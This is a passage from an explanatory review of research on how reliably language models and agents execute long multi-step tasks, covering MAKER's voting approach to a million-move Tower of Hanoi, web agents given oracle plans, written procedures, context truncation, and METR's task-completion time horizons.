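The errors resemble those in the other experiments. Models dropped or repeated items when they copied a list from one step to the next, and small models sometimes misjudged whether 10 equals 10. GPT-4o averaged 112.5 correct steps before its first error, in traces that averaged 125.8 steps, and it often failed near the end by skipping a step. A typical omission was the last check of a loop's condition, just before the program leaves the loop. Many programs would return the same result without that step in the trace, so a test that scores only the final answer would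 often miss the error.

Adding worked examples to the prompt helped only up to a point. Llama 3.1 70B got 38.6% of the longest traces right with eight examples but only 23.4% with 32, although the prompt still fit within its context window. All the examples were correct and showed the same program, so the model's own mistakes can't explain the drop, which looks like long-context degradation.

### A proposed ceiling and newer models

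The single-answer results are also relevant to the claim in *The Deterministic Horizon* that models have a built-in limit on state tracking. The paper tested 12 models on puzzles that required rearranging items into a target order, and it puts the point where unaided accuracy falls below 50% at 19 to 31 moves. It attributes the limit to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, spreading more thinly as the reasoning gets longer. In its model of GPT-4o's errors, the error rate starts at about 2% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step.

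With that error rate, a 120-step task would succeed less than once in 10,000 tries. Gemini 2.5 Pro could sum 120 keys at least 80% of the time, and o1 and DeepSeek-R1 got more than 90% of program traces right, so a ceiling of about 30 steps can't apply to state tracking in general. In the puzzles, the model also has to find the moves, so some of its failures are probably failures of planning. It also has more to keep track of, because the puzzles involve a full arrangement of items instead of one running total.

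*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested frontier models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a related task. Each model gets a set of logical rules and must decide whether a statement follows from them. This test too mixes planning with execution, because the rules supply the knowledge but the model has to work out which ones to apply and in what order.

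Accuracy still fell as the required chain of deductions grew longer, and it fell faster for provable statements than for unprovable ones. The paper links this difference to the models' conservative bias. A model that tends to answer "not provable" when it fails to find a proof will be right about unprovable statements at any depth, so accuracy on provable statements is a better measure of how many deductions it can chain together.

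GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth and only modestly more on deeper problems, while Qwen3.5 wrote steadily more. The paper suggests that the first group uses its reasoning efficiently. These models may instead sometimes stop before reaching the end of the chain, much as the thinking models of 2025 wrote less reasoning on the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Output length isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. Because the model has to find the proof itself, a wrong answer also doesn't show whether it chose the wrong rule or misapplied the right one.

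## A million Hanoi moves without an error

In November 2025, a system called MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). Its developers, most of whom work at Cognizant AI Lab, built it on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-thinking model. The thinking models in Apple's experiment had begun to fail at 7 or 8 disks.

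In MAKER, each call to the model covers at most one move. A program makes the calls, compares the answers and passes on the disk positions, so the result shows what a model and a program can do together.

### One move per call

Each call starts with an empty context. The prompt gives the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy is the non-recursive rule that the Apple team did not test. It alternates between moving the smallest disk and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The model replies with its move and the resulting position, and the program copies both into the next prompt.

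Writing out the position gives the model another chance to make an error, but it means the model no longer has to remember anything. Apple's recursive pseudocode would also have required each call to pass on its place in the recursion.

The program treats an answer that is longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted as a sign of confusion, so it discards the answer and asks again. The team calls this red-flagging. In one long answer, the model failed to account for disk 1 lying on disk 2. It counted three legal moves, although the instructions said there would be one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens. The shortest answer in the first round was 256 tokens long.

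The format check also rejects any position that does not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, so it catches lost or duplicated disks. It does not check whether the move is legal.

### The arithmetic of a vote

For each move, the program collects answers until one leads every other by k votes. Suppose each answer is correct with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same. This is the worst case, because wrong answers that differ split their votes.

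For every sequence of votes in which the correct answer wins by k, there is a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins by k. The winning sequence has k more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The probability that the vote picks the correct answer is therefore

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, (1 − p)/p is about 0.001 and its cube is about one in a billion, so a vote would go wrong about once in a billion moves. Raising the formula's result to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run.

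| Accuracy of one answer | No vote (k = 1) | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | practically 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 0.99 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 34% | 99% |

Voting can also work with much less accurate models. At 90% accuracy, requiring a lead of eight votes would give a model a 98% chance of completing the puzzle.

### What the votes cost

At p = 0.999, raising the required lead, k, by one vote allows a task about a thousand times longer with the same risk of failure. A 30-disk puzzle has over a billion moves, and k = 4 would give it about the same 99.9% chance of success. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, s. When p is high, each move takes little more than k answers, so the total number of answers grows as s × ln(s).

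The cost rises much faster if each call has to produce several moves. An answer containing m moves is entirely correct with probability p^m, and two answers support each other only if they match on every move. Meyerson and colleagues estimate the total cost as

c × s × k / (p^(m − 1) × (2p − 1)),

where c is the cost of generating one move. With k held fixed and p = 0.99, making 100 moves per call costs 2.7 times as much as making one, and making 1,000 costs about 23,000 times as much. The estimate assumes that a call for m moves costs m times as much as a call for one. In practice several moves could share one prompt, so small groups of moves may be cheaper than the formula implies.

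The team used these estimates to choose a model. Among the proprietary models, gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token and o3-mini the lowest error rate, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B would have been even cheaper, but the team found the service that ran it less reliable. A more expensive thinking model would have cost more even without any errors, because the task needs over a million calls.

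MAKER is still an inefficient way to solve the puzzle. It generates three answers of 256 tokens for every move, or about 800 million output tokens in total, while writing out the list of moves once would take about 10 million.

### How the run went

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on random samples of moves, giving each model the correct position each time. Small non-thinking models did about as well as more advanced thinking models. Error rates also stayed stable as the number of disks increased.

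The team then checked whether gpt-4.1-mini repeated its errors. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong in both runs. At an error rate of around one in a thousand, each run would have contained only about ten wrong moves, so this is what one would expect if the errors were independent. But the test was too small to find a few error-prone moves among a million.

In the full run, errors tended to recur on some moves. If errors were independent, only one or two moves in the whole puzzle should have had wrong answers in both of the first two votes. There were many more when the team allowed long answers and used a lenient program that repaired bad formatting. Rejecting long or badly formatted answers, called red-flagging, reduced the number. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, but they were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average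 error rate. Red-flagging helped mainly by removing errors that tended to recur on the same move.

Move 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The third peg held eleven disks, with disk 2 on top and disk 14 at the bottom, and the correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In some answers, the model read the peg from the wrong end and moved disk 13 onto disk 14. An error rate of one in a thousand would almost never produce such a close vote, so the model must have been unusually error-prone at this position, though the team could see no reason for it.

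The wrong answers agreed on the move but not on the resulting position, with some putting disk 13 at the bottom of the peg and others at the top. MAKER treats a move and its resulting position as a single answer, so the wrong votes were split between two candidates. The correct answer led both by three after 18 votes, so it must have received eight, nine or ten. The wrong move therefore received between eight and ten votes, and a count of moves alone would have been roughly tied. When the team drew more answers, the correct one's lead grew, so it might have won even if only moves had been counted.

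The perfect score comes from a single run, so it doesn't show how often MAKER would succeed. The number of undecided moves is better evidence for the theory because it covers a million votes. That number fell exponentially after the first three rounds, as the formula predicts.

### What stable error rates suggest about long conversations

In the running-sum study, step accuracy fell as the conversation went on. In MAKER, the last call has the same form as the first, and adding disks makes the task much longer but each prompt only slightly longer. The stable error rates suggest that the decline in long conversations comes from what accumulates in the context rather than from the number of steps completed.

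MAKER can't separate the effect of a long context from self-conditioning, because a fresh call removes both the old text and the old mistakes. Its measurements also started from a correct position every time, so they show that the model's accuracy does not fall with distance into the puzzle, but they don't show whether it can recover from an earlier error.

Shortening the context periodically may not be enough. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested a method that let the model make as many moves as it chose, then restarted it from the current position. Asking for one move at a time generally worked better on both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. But GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on larger puzzles, partly because it handled some difficult moves better after making a few easy ones.

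### Why voting barely helped with the running sum

Voting had helped Gemma3-12B only slightly on the running sum, even though Sinha and colleagues sampled enough answers at each turn to use as many tokens as it did with chain of thought. With two keys per turn, voting did worse than chain of thought.

Voting would have helped much more if the errors had been independent. A model with a constant step accuracy of 95% has a 50% horizon of about 14 turns. With independent errors, requiring a lead of three votes would raise its accuracy to 99.985% and its horizon to about 4,750 turns. Since the gain was so small, many of the samples must have made the same mistakes.

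Sinha and colleagues did not test why. One likely reason is that all the samples at a given turn were generated from the same conversation, including its earlier mistakes, so whatever caused an error in one could cause it in the others. The model also had to answer immediately, while MAKER's model worked through each position in writing, so its samples could go wrong in different places. Combining a vote with the sliding window, which had helped by itself, would help test the first explanation, but the study tried the two remedies separately.

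### Moves that a model usually gets wrong

Fresh calls don't guarantee that voting will work either. Pushkin and Abbé gave OpenAI's o4-mini a strategy for Checker Jumping that avoids dead ends, unlike the search procedure in Apple's test. They asked for one move per call and required a lead of three votes. The table gives the share of 50 runs that succeeded, along with results for their own method, LEAD.

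| Checkers per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Voting failed on a task of 195 moves because the errors were concentrated in a few moves. On the larger boards, o4-mini got some moves wrong more than half the time, and voting makes errors on such moves even more likely. If p is 0.4, the formula gives a 23% chance of choosing correctly with k = 3 and less than 2% with k = 10. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the same model's error rate was at most 8% on every move.

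In the examples Pushkin and Abbé inspected, o4-mini's main mistake was to drop one checker from a long row of identical checkers when it wrote out the new board. Their voting test did not include red-flagging, which they doubt would catch such consistent errors. But a check that counts the pieces, as MAKER's counts disks, would reject a board with a missing checker. The result is stronger evidence against voting alone than against MAKER as a whole.

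LEAD accepts a move if several independent answers agree. If they disagree, it prompts the model for eight moves in a row, starting from both the current position and the one before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then takes a vote on the next move only, so long answers don't have to match in full.

A model can do better on a difficult move if it starts a move or two earlier. On a board with 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started from that position, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. The extra calls use more tokens, however. With 13 checkers per side, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone.

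### What people supplied

Meyerson and colleagues chose MAKER's strategy, the division into single moves and the format of the position. They say they did this deliberately to study execution. They add that models most often suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one, so finding it was probably not the main obstacle.

The format may matter more than it appears to. Each Hanoi disk has its own number, while the checkers in Pushkin and Abbé's puzzle are identical letters that are easy to miscount. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would reduce the errors but did not test this. Someone who divides a task into steps may therefore also need to describe its state in a form the model can copy reliably.

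The design also makes it hard to say how much each part contributed, because MAKER used a different model and strategy from Apple's experiment, asked for less work per call, and added voting. Meyerson and colleagues describe the result as a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that the system solved a problem a single agent could not. But they did not run single models on the 20-disk puzzle. They used each model's error rate on individual moves to calculate how far it would get. The agents are also all copies of one model with the same instructions.

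Although a short program could solve the puzzle, the team argues that it is a convenient test of whether systems built on language models can carry out very long tasks. That is reasonable, but MAKER also relies on a program for part of the execution. The program stores the position, counts the votes and stops after the right number of moves. A model working alone would have to keep track of its own place, which gpt-oss-120b failed to do when it skipped rounds of MD5.

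MAKER therefore shows that a program can turn accurate single steps into a reliable whole, but not that a language model can execute a million steps by itself.

### Insight and execution

Meyerson and colleagues divide what language models do into insight (coming up with ideas, plans and strategies) and execution (following through on them). This is close to the distinction between planning and execution. Cognizant's announcement, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes MAKER as "flawless execution of a known plan" and names planning and idea generation as the next step.

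The team made a small start on this with multiplication. Copies of gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, voted on the proposals, solved the parts and voted on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The model found the split itself, but multiplication can be broken up in well-known ways, and its answers are easy to compare with one another.

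Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) later took up parts of the approach in *PRIME*, which combines a model that executes steps, a model that checks them, and a coordinator that can go back after an error. They report that average accuracy rose from 26.8% to 93.8% on their own benchmark of 86 tasks, and they credit most of the gain to repeated checking. But the tasks include sorting and long division, which have known procedures, so the result is little evidence of an ability to find a plan.

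Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entangled Planning*, tested a system that automatically divides more open-ended tasks and gives each part its own context. They report better results than strong alternatives on travel planning, simulated science experiments and questions that require several facts, with up to 82% fewer tokens. *OneDayAgent* (2026) uses a similar design for everyday requests, passing the accumulated state to later sub-tasks but not the full record of earlier actions. Both systems use separate contexts, as MAKER does, but their sub-tasks are much larger than a single move and harder to put to a vote.

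Voting requires answers that can be compared. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) addresses this by choosing sub-tasks whose outputs several agents can produce independently and check against each other. Disk moves and numbers are easy to compare, but two good summaries of a report may have hardly a sentence in common. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that judgement could also be wrong.

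Splitting a task also does not improve reliability by itself. If every step has the same accuracy, ten runs of ten steps are as likely to all succeed as one run of a hundred. Splitting helps only if accuracy would otherwise fall as the run gets longer, or if something catches errors between the parts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of 23,392 agent runs, recommends splitting long tasks and restarting the agent at each boundary as the most effective way to improve reliability. It bases this on the decline in reliability on longer tasks, which is a good reason to expect restarts to help if the agent can pass on what the next part needs.

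How much information an agent has to pass on depends on the task. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) describes a simulated household in which one agent explores and tells another where to find the objects it needs. The second agent needs little more than a note that an egg is on a particular countertop. Dividing a task can also make performance worse. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites an experiment with PlanCraft, a planning task with strictly ordered steps, in which every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. According to the explanation it cites, dividing the task created coordination work without making the task easier. The Tower of Hanoi is just as sequential, but MAKER's calls don't need to negotiate, because a short description of the position contains all the information each one needs.

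An open task may also change while the agent works on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that plans go stale on long tasks and that agents may revise them based on faulty observations. Voting offers little protection against such revisions, because every copy of the model would work from the same faulty observation.

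## Agents that are given a plan or a written procedure

An agent on a live website can fail in more ways than a model adding numbers. It may click the wrong button, invent a web address, or reach a page that doesn't look as expected. To find out how many of an agent's failures come from planning, researchers give it a correct plan, often called an oracle plan, and compare its performance with how it does when it plans for itself.

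### Human plans for web agents

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) made this comparison on 104 tasks from Mind2Web-Live, a benchmark that uses live websites. One task is to find the opening hours of the GameStop shop nearest a given zip code and set that shop as the home store. The benchmark's annotators had marked the points that a successful run must pass through. A model turned those points into short plans, which the researchers checked and corrected. The agent then worked through the plan one sub-goal at a time, and a model judged whether it had achieved each one.

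Given these human plans, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano completed 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17.3%. With 104 tasks, each rate has a standard error of 4 or 5 percentage points, so chance could explain the gap between gpt-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 but is unlikely to explain the gap between gpt-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models are small and inexpensive, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best agents of 2026 can do.

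gpt-5-nano did better with the human plans than with plans it wrote in ordinary language. With plans it wrote in PDDL, a formal notation that gives each action preconditions and effects, it did almost as well as with the human plans. The table compares the three kinds of plan.

| Source of the plan | Average sub-goals | Average actions taken | Steps that match a human step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3.0 | 7.1 | – |
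| gpt-5-nano, ordinary language | 5.5 | 11.9 | 70.6% |
| gpt-5-nano, PDDL | 4.4 | 8.9 | 84.6% |

The model's own plans were longer than necessary but rarely left out important steps. They omitted 4.2% of the human steps in ordinary language and 2.2% in PDDL, so supplying a correct plan could fix few omissions.

With the human plans, gpt-5-nano achieved every sub-goal in 38.5% of tasks. If every plan had three sub-goals and they succeeded independently, the success rate per sub-goal would be about 73%. At that rate, an agent would often fail even short tasks. In the running sum, by contrast, the larger models were almost perfect on the first turn and failed only as the number of turns grew.

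About 34% of gpt-5-nano's actions left the page unchanged, and 32% of its attempts to open a web address directly led to a page that did not exist. In about 10% of failed cases, it repeated the same action more than three times. On the Six Flags theme park website, it tried and failed three times to choose "Great Escape Park" from a menu. Another agent that had to filter by a safety department clicked a button labelled "Safety", which led to a page about the company's safety practices.

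The way an agent enters its actions also affected its errors. 34% of gpt-5-nano's actions were invalid when it had to write out both the action and its target, compared with 2% when it chose from a numbered list of possible actions. With the list, however, it tended to choose arbitrarily when it was unsure.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that low-level execution is the main bottleneck, but they use "execution" more broadly than Sinha and colleagues do. A sub-goal such as "go to the ticket store section" does not specify which links to click or in what order, so the agent still has to do some small-scale planning. Aghzal and colleagues also found that when the model's own plan split a human step into smaller ones, the split often let the agent complete a step it had otherwise failed, so the human plans evidently left out some useful planning.

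The success rates also depend on gpt-5-nano's judgments. The researchers checked 50 of its final verdicts and agreed with 43. Errors at that rate could move the success rates by several points, but an agent that nearly always succeeds once it has a good plan would probably still score high.

### Perfect hints in small games

In some simple games, a program can work out the best next action at every point, so an experimenter can give an agent much more detailed guidance than on a website. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) uses three such games. In ListWorld, the agent deletes unwanted items from a list. In TreeWorld, it searches a tree for a particular value, and in GridWorld, it crosses a grid while avoiding holes.

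The researchers could tell the agent the next sub-task, the exact current state, or both. When they supplied the state, they could also delete the history of earlier turns. They mainly tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and turned thinking mode off. The models still wrote out their reasoning before each action.

In ListWorld, an agent may know which item its next sub-task is to remove and still fail because it has lost track of the item's position. Suppose the list is 4, 7, 2, 9 and the agent has to reduce it to 7, 9. Positions count from zero, so it first deletes position 0 to remove the 4, which moves the 2 from position 2 to position 1. If the agent still uses the old numbering, it will then delete position 2 and lose the 9, which it cannot restore.

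Giving Google's Gemma 3 models hints about the next sub-task barely improved their performance on ListWorld, but the exact state and a shorter history helped a lot. In GridWorld, hints helped and removing the history hurt performance. In TreeWorld, the exact state helped most, probably because the agent has to remember which branches it has not yet searched.

Removing the history helped the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but hurt those with 14 and 32 billion, even though the exact state contained everything needed to choose the best action. Small models may be more easily distracted by the history, while larger ones can apparently make some use of it.

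At some lengths, the agents chose a best action more than 60% of the time but almost never finished the task, as expected from the compounding-error formula. Rakhsha and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may fail to follow a hint. Failing to carry out a correctly described next step would be an execution error, so the test still depends on execution when hints are given.

### A scripted planner for a robot

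*Alpha* (2026) compares a language model with a scripted planner, which served as the oracle, for controlling robots that handle objects. In 75 matched episodes, many with deliberate faults in perception, movement or physical conditions, the script succeeded in 48 and the language model in 33.

The script and the model differed only in the 15 episodes that tested corrupted plans, where the script always succeeded and the model never did. In the other 60 episodes, both planners succeeded on the same 33, so replacing the model's plans with correct ones would not have helped. The remaining 27 failures appear to come from the physical side of the task.

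*Alpha* concludes that the model has no reasoning deficit under such disturbances. This conclusion is too strong, because the tasks may have been easy to plan. The planners matched perfectly across 60 episodes, which suggests that the choice of planner hardly mattered to the outcome. The result also concerns execution by a robot, so it is weak evidence about whether a language model can carry out a long list of steps.

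### Written procedures

A standard operating procedure is a document that sets out how to do a recurring job. An agent given one has to apply its general instructions to a specific case. Researchers have built benchmarks to test this skill, including *SOP-Bench* (2025), which uses complex industrial procedures.

*SOP-Agent* (2025) reports results for GPT-4 in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as finding an object, heating it and putting it somewhere. A house can have more than 50 locations, so the agent needs a sensible way to search. GPT-4 completed 80.6% of tasks when given a written procedure and 88.8% when also given worked examples. Even with both, it was unreliable on two of the six types of task, though it succeeded more than 90% of the time on some of the others.

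A procedure helps most when it contains something the agent doesn't already do. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) describes an automatic method that writes advice for agents and keeps the versions that work. For ALFWorld, the advice included a sequence for moving an object: go to it, take it, go to the destination, and put it down. The advice significantly improved a 7-billion-parameter agent's performance. Similar advice made no clear difference to a 30-billion-parameter agent handling retail customer service, which already followed most of the shop's policy from the documents it had.

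The ALFWorld gain may not have come from the sequence of steps. The same advice included an instruction never to repeat an action that had produced the message "Nothing happens", which helps the agent notice a failure rather than choose a plan. The two settings also differ in both model and task, so comparing them can't show that larger models generally benefit less from procedures.

A procedure can also make an agent perform worse. *From Plan to Action* (2026) tested coding agents with a standard plan for fixing a software fault: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, write a patch, and validate it. Agents performed worse with a plan that left out reproduction or validation than with no plan.

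The agents without a plan still went through phases of the standard plan, probably because they had learned those phases in training. Comparing agents with and without a supplied plan therefore often means comparing two plans, the experimenter's and the model's own. If the model's own plan is good, the supplied one will make little difference, even on a task where planning matters a lot.

Most experiments also give the agent the right procedure. A company may have hundreds of procedures, and *SOPRAG* (2026) points out that work on agents has largely neglected the problem of finding the correct one. If an agent faithfully follows the wrong procedure, the result is wrong even though the agent made no execution error.

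### Keeping the plan in the context

Agents on long tasks eventually run out of context window, so developers use programs that summarise or delete old messages. A plan written at the start is an obvious candidate for deletion. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) tested what happens when an agent loses parts of its history. They ran Llama-3.1-70B on 30 ALFWorld tasks, five times each, under four conditions. Whenever the history was shortened, the agent kept its basic instructions and the four most recent messages.

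| What the agent could see | Successful runs out of 150 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85 | 56.7% |
| Shortened history | 33 | 22.0% |
| Shortened history plus the plan | 31 | 20.7% |
| Shortened history plus occasional reminders of the plan | 37 | 24.7% |

The revised paper states that the drop of 34.7 points from the first row to the second cannot be attributed to removing the plan. The third row supports this, since agents that kept the plan did no better than agents that lost it. A summary published with the original version, titled *Plans Don't Persist* (2026), had concluded that agents depend on the plan remaining in the context.

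Shortening the history also deleted the agent's earlier actions and observations. An agent looking for a mug may still have the instruction to find one and put it in the microwave, but no record of which cupboards it has already opened. Mehta and Datta therefore recommend keeping a broader record that includes the goal, important results and unfinished sub-goals. In Rakhsha and colleagues' games, small models could do without their history because they received an exact description of the current state instead.

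The original records contain only totals, so Mehta and Datta give no confidence intervals. Five runs of one task are not fully independent, but even if each task counted as a single observation, the 34.7-point drop would be nearly three standard errors. The second and third rows differ by only two runs out of 150. The large loss from shortening the history is therefore probably real, and keeping the plan clearly did not reverse it, though it may have helped slightly.

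In a separate test on 30 tasks, repeatedly adding the plan back to the context also did not help. The number of tasks solved differed by at most one between agents with no reminders, occasional reminders and constant reminders.

Mehta and Datta also replayed the same actions and observations with and without the exchange in which the agent had written its plan, and compared the model's internal activity just before each action. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, on a scale where zero means the two patterns of activity point in the same direction.

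The replayed history included the agent's later thoughts, which could repeat parts of the plan, so both versions may have contained much of the same information. The result therefore does not mean that the model forgot the plan after one action. In an exploratory test with a Qwen3 thinking model, the difference grew over time. These measurements show how much one exchange affects the model's internal activity, but they cannot by themselves show whether the agent still needs it.

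### Annotated failures

The experiments so far change what an agent receives. Sinha and colleagues instead looked for the cause of failures in records of failed runs. They wanted to see whether self-conditioning, in which a model's visible mistakes make further mistakes more likely, also occurs in realistic tasks. They used failures that Zhu and colleagues had annotated on three benchmarks: ALFWorld, GAIA (questions for general assistants) and WebShop (a simulated online shop).

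Sinha and colleagues looked for runs in which the agent repeated earlier mistakes until it failed. They estimate that roughly 20% of failures in GAIA, 48% in ALFWorld and 33% in WebShop resemble self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

These percentages are suggestive at best, because Sinha and colleagues searched by hand for a pattern they already expected, and they acknowledge that whether a step is correct is subjective in such tasks. Some of the labels they counted also describe planning. One, "inefficient plan", covers plans that are too long or illogical because of earlier errors. Another covers cases where the agent notices a failure but blames the wrong cause, which misguides its next plan.

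A repeated mistake also isn't necessarily caused by the first one. An agent may fail twice because the step is hard both times, or because its first error left it in the wrong room. Failed runs alone don't show which explanation is right, so the running-sum study had to alter the model's history.

In one ALFWorld annotation, an agent's notes left out which objects it had visited and what it had done there, and its later notes omitted the same details. This could be self-conditioning, in which the agent imitates its earlier flawed notes. But the missing information would have harmed later decisions even without such imitation.

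The same difficulty arises in research work. *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability* (2025), which Sinha and colleagues cite among earlier work on execution failures, argues that AI systems are weak at carrying out research rather than at having ideas. But a research idea is a far less complete plan than the list of keys in a running sum. Someone who turns it into an experiment has to choose the data, the comparisons and the code, and decide what to do when the first version fails. Poor implementation can therefore include a lot of poor planning.

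### Surprises, detours and repairs

On a real task, an agent may have to change a plan because the plan assumed something false about the world. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025) includes an extreme example in which the model had to write every move in advance. Kimi-K2.5 had to reach a red ball on a 32 × 32 grid with 160 other objects. It wrote 23 moves, where a correct solution needed 20. One move ran into an occupied cell, and the plan repeated that move eight more times before changing direction. The agent finished eight cells from the ball. A program carried out the moves exactly as written, so more accurate execution would not have helped, and the agent needed instead to see that the move had failed and change the plan.

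Aghzal and colleagues let a web agent that had failed either continue from its last successful sub-goal or start again with a new plan. One round of replanning substantially raised its success rate. The new plans were less similar to the human plans, but the agent completed more of their sub-goals, perhaps because it had already seen the site.

Part of that gain may come from having a second attempt. A comparison with an agent that retried its original plan would show more clearly how much the replanning contributed. The lower resemblance to human plans partly results from the instructions, which told an agent continuing its old plan to list only the remaining steps.

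Real tasks also usually have several correct paths, unlike the running sum. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), one ALFWorld agent has instructions to use the plan as a hint and ignore it where it does not fit what the task currently requires. Rakhsha and colleagues allow for alternative paths by counting a step as correct if it belongs to any of the best solutions, but this is possible only because a program can compute those solutions.

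Some mistakes are also easier to undo than others. A wrong step in GridWorld may add a few moves, but a wrong deletion in ListWorld makes the task impossible to complete, so ListWorld had a large gap between step accuracy and task success. On a website, an agent can usually leave the wrong page, but it may not be able to cancel an order.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models on planning problems with solutions of 2 to 30 actions. When the agents could inspect the current state before acting, they did not do so and committed to actions that could be impossible or dangerous. They also rarely recognised problems that had no solution, although the researchers had told them that such problems might occur.

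Agents most often failed by attempting actions whose preconditions did not hold, such as putting down an object they had not picked up. The paper recommends a validator, a program that blocks such actions. Blocking them would prevent some damage, but the agent would still have to find an action that leads to the goal.

The models in that study failed to reach the goal at all in most cases, and the most expensive methods cost 20 to 30 times as much without improving average success. Planning is therefore still a serious weakness on some short problems. The human plans for web tasks had only about three sub-goals, which the models could usually identify for themselves. A correct plan would probably help much more on a task where each action depends on several earlier ones and the right order is hard to find.

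## Whether execution sets how long AI agents can work

In early 2025, the best AI agents succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. A year later, they succeeded about as often on tasks that take about 12 hours. If agents fail at long tasks mainly because small mistakes accumulate, more reliable execution could account for most of this progress. But an agent fixing a fault in an unfamiliar program must also work out what to do, and agents may have become better at that too.

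### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by the time a person needs for it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it uses experts' estimates instead. An agent makes six attempts at every task, with tools and a limit on tokens and time. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

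A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times also know little about the project beforehand, so someone familiar with the code might need much less time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. It estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR later adopted a larger set of tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

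The highest values on this larger set are the least certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set contains few very long tasks, that many of the human completion times for these are guesses, and that the best models now solve nearly everything in the set. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a horizon of 16 hours or more, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The estimates also depend on how the data are analysed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

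METR extended the measure in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

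### The case for execution

Each doubling of the horizon takes a smaller gain in step accuracy than the last, and Sinha and colleagues apply this to METR's measure. After d doublings from a 50% horizon of one step, a model needs an accuracy of

p = 2^(−1/2^d).

The first doubling of task length requires a gain of 20.7 percentage points in per-step accuracy, while the fifth requires only 2.1. This could explain how METR's time horizons grow exponentially while scores on short questions level off.

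The same arithmetic applies to METR's figures if each minute of human time counts as a step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a horizon of 60 minutes on the larger set of tasks, would complete each step with a probability of 98.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon 12 times as long, at 12 hours, but its probability would be only about one percentage point higher, at 99.9%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate per minute of human time fits the data of Kwa and colleagues well. In his model, an agent with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability

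0.5^(t/h).

The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord suggests that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

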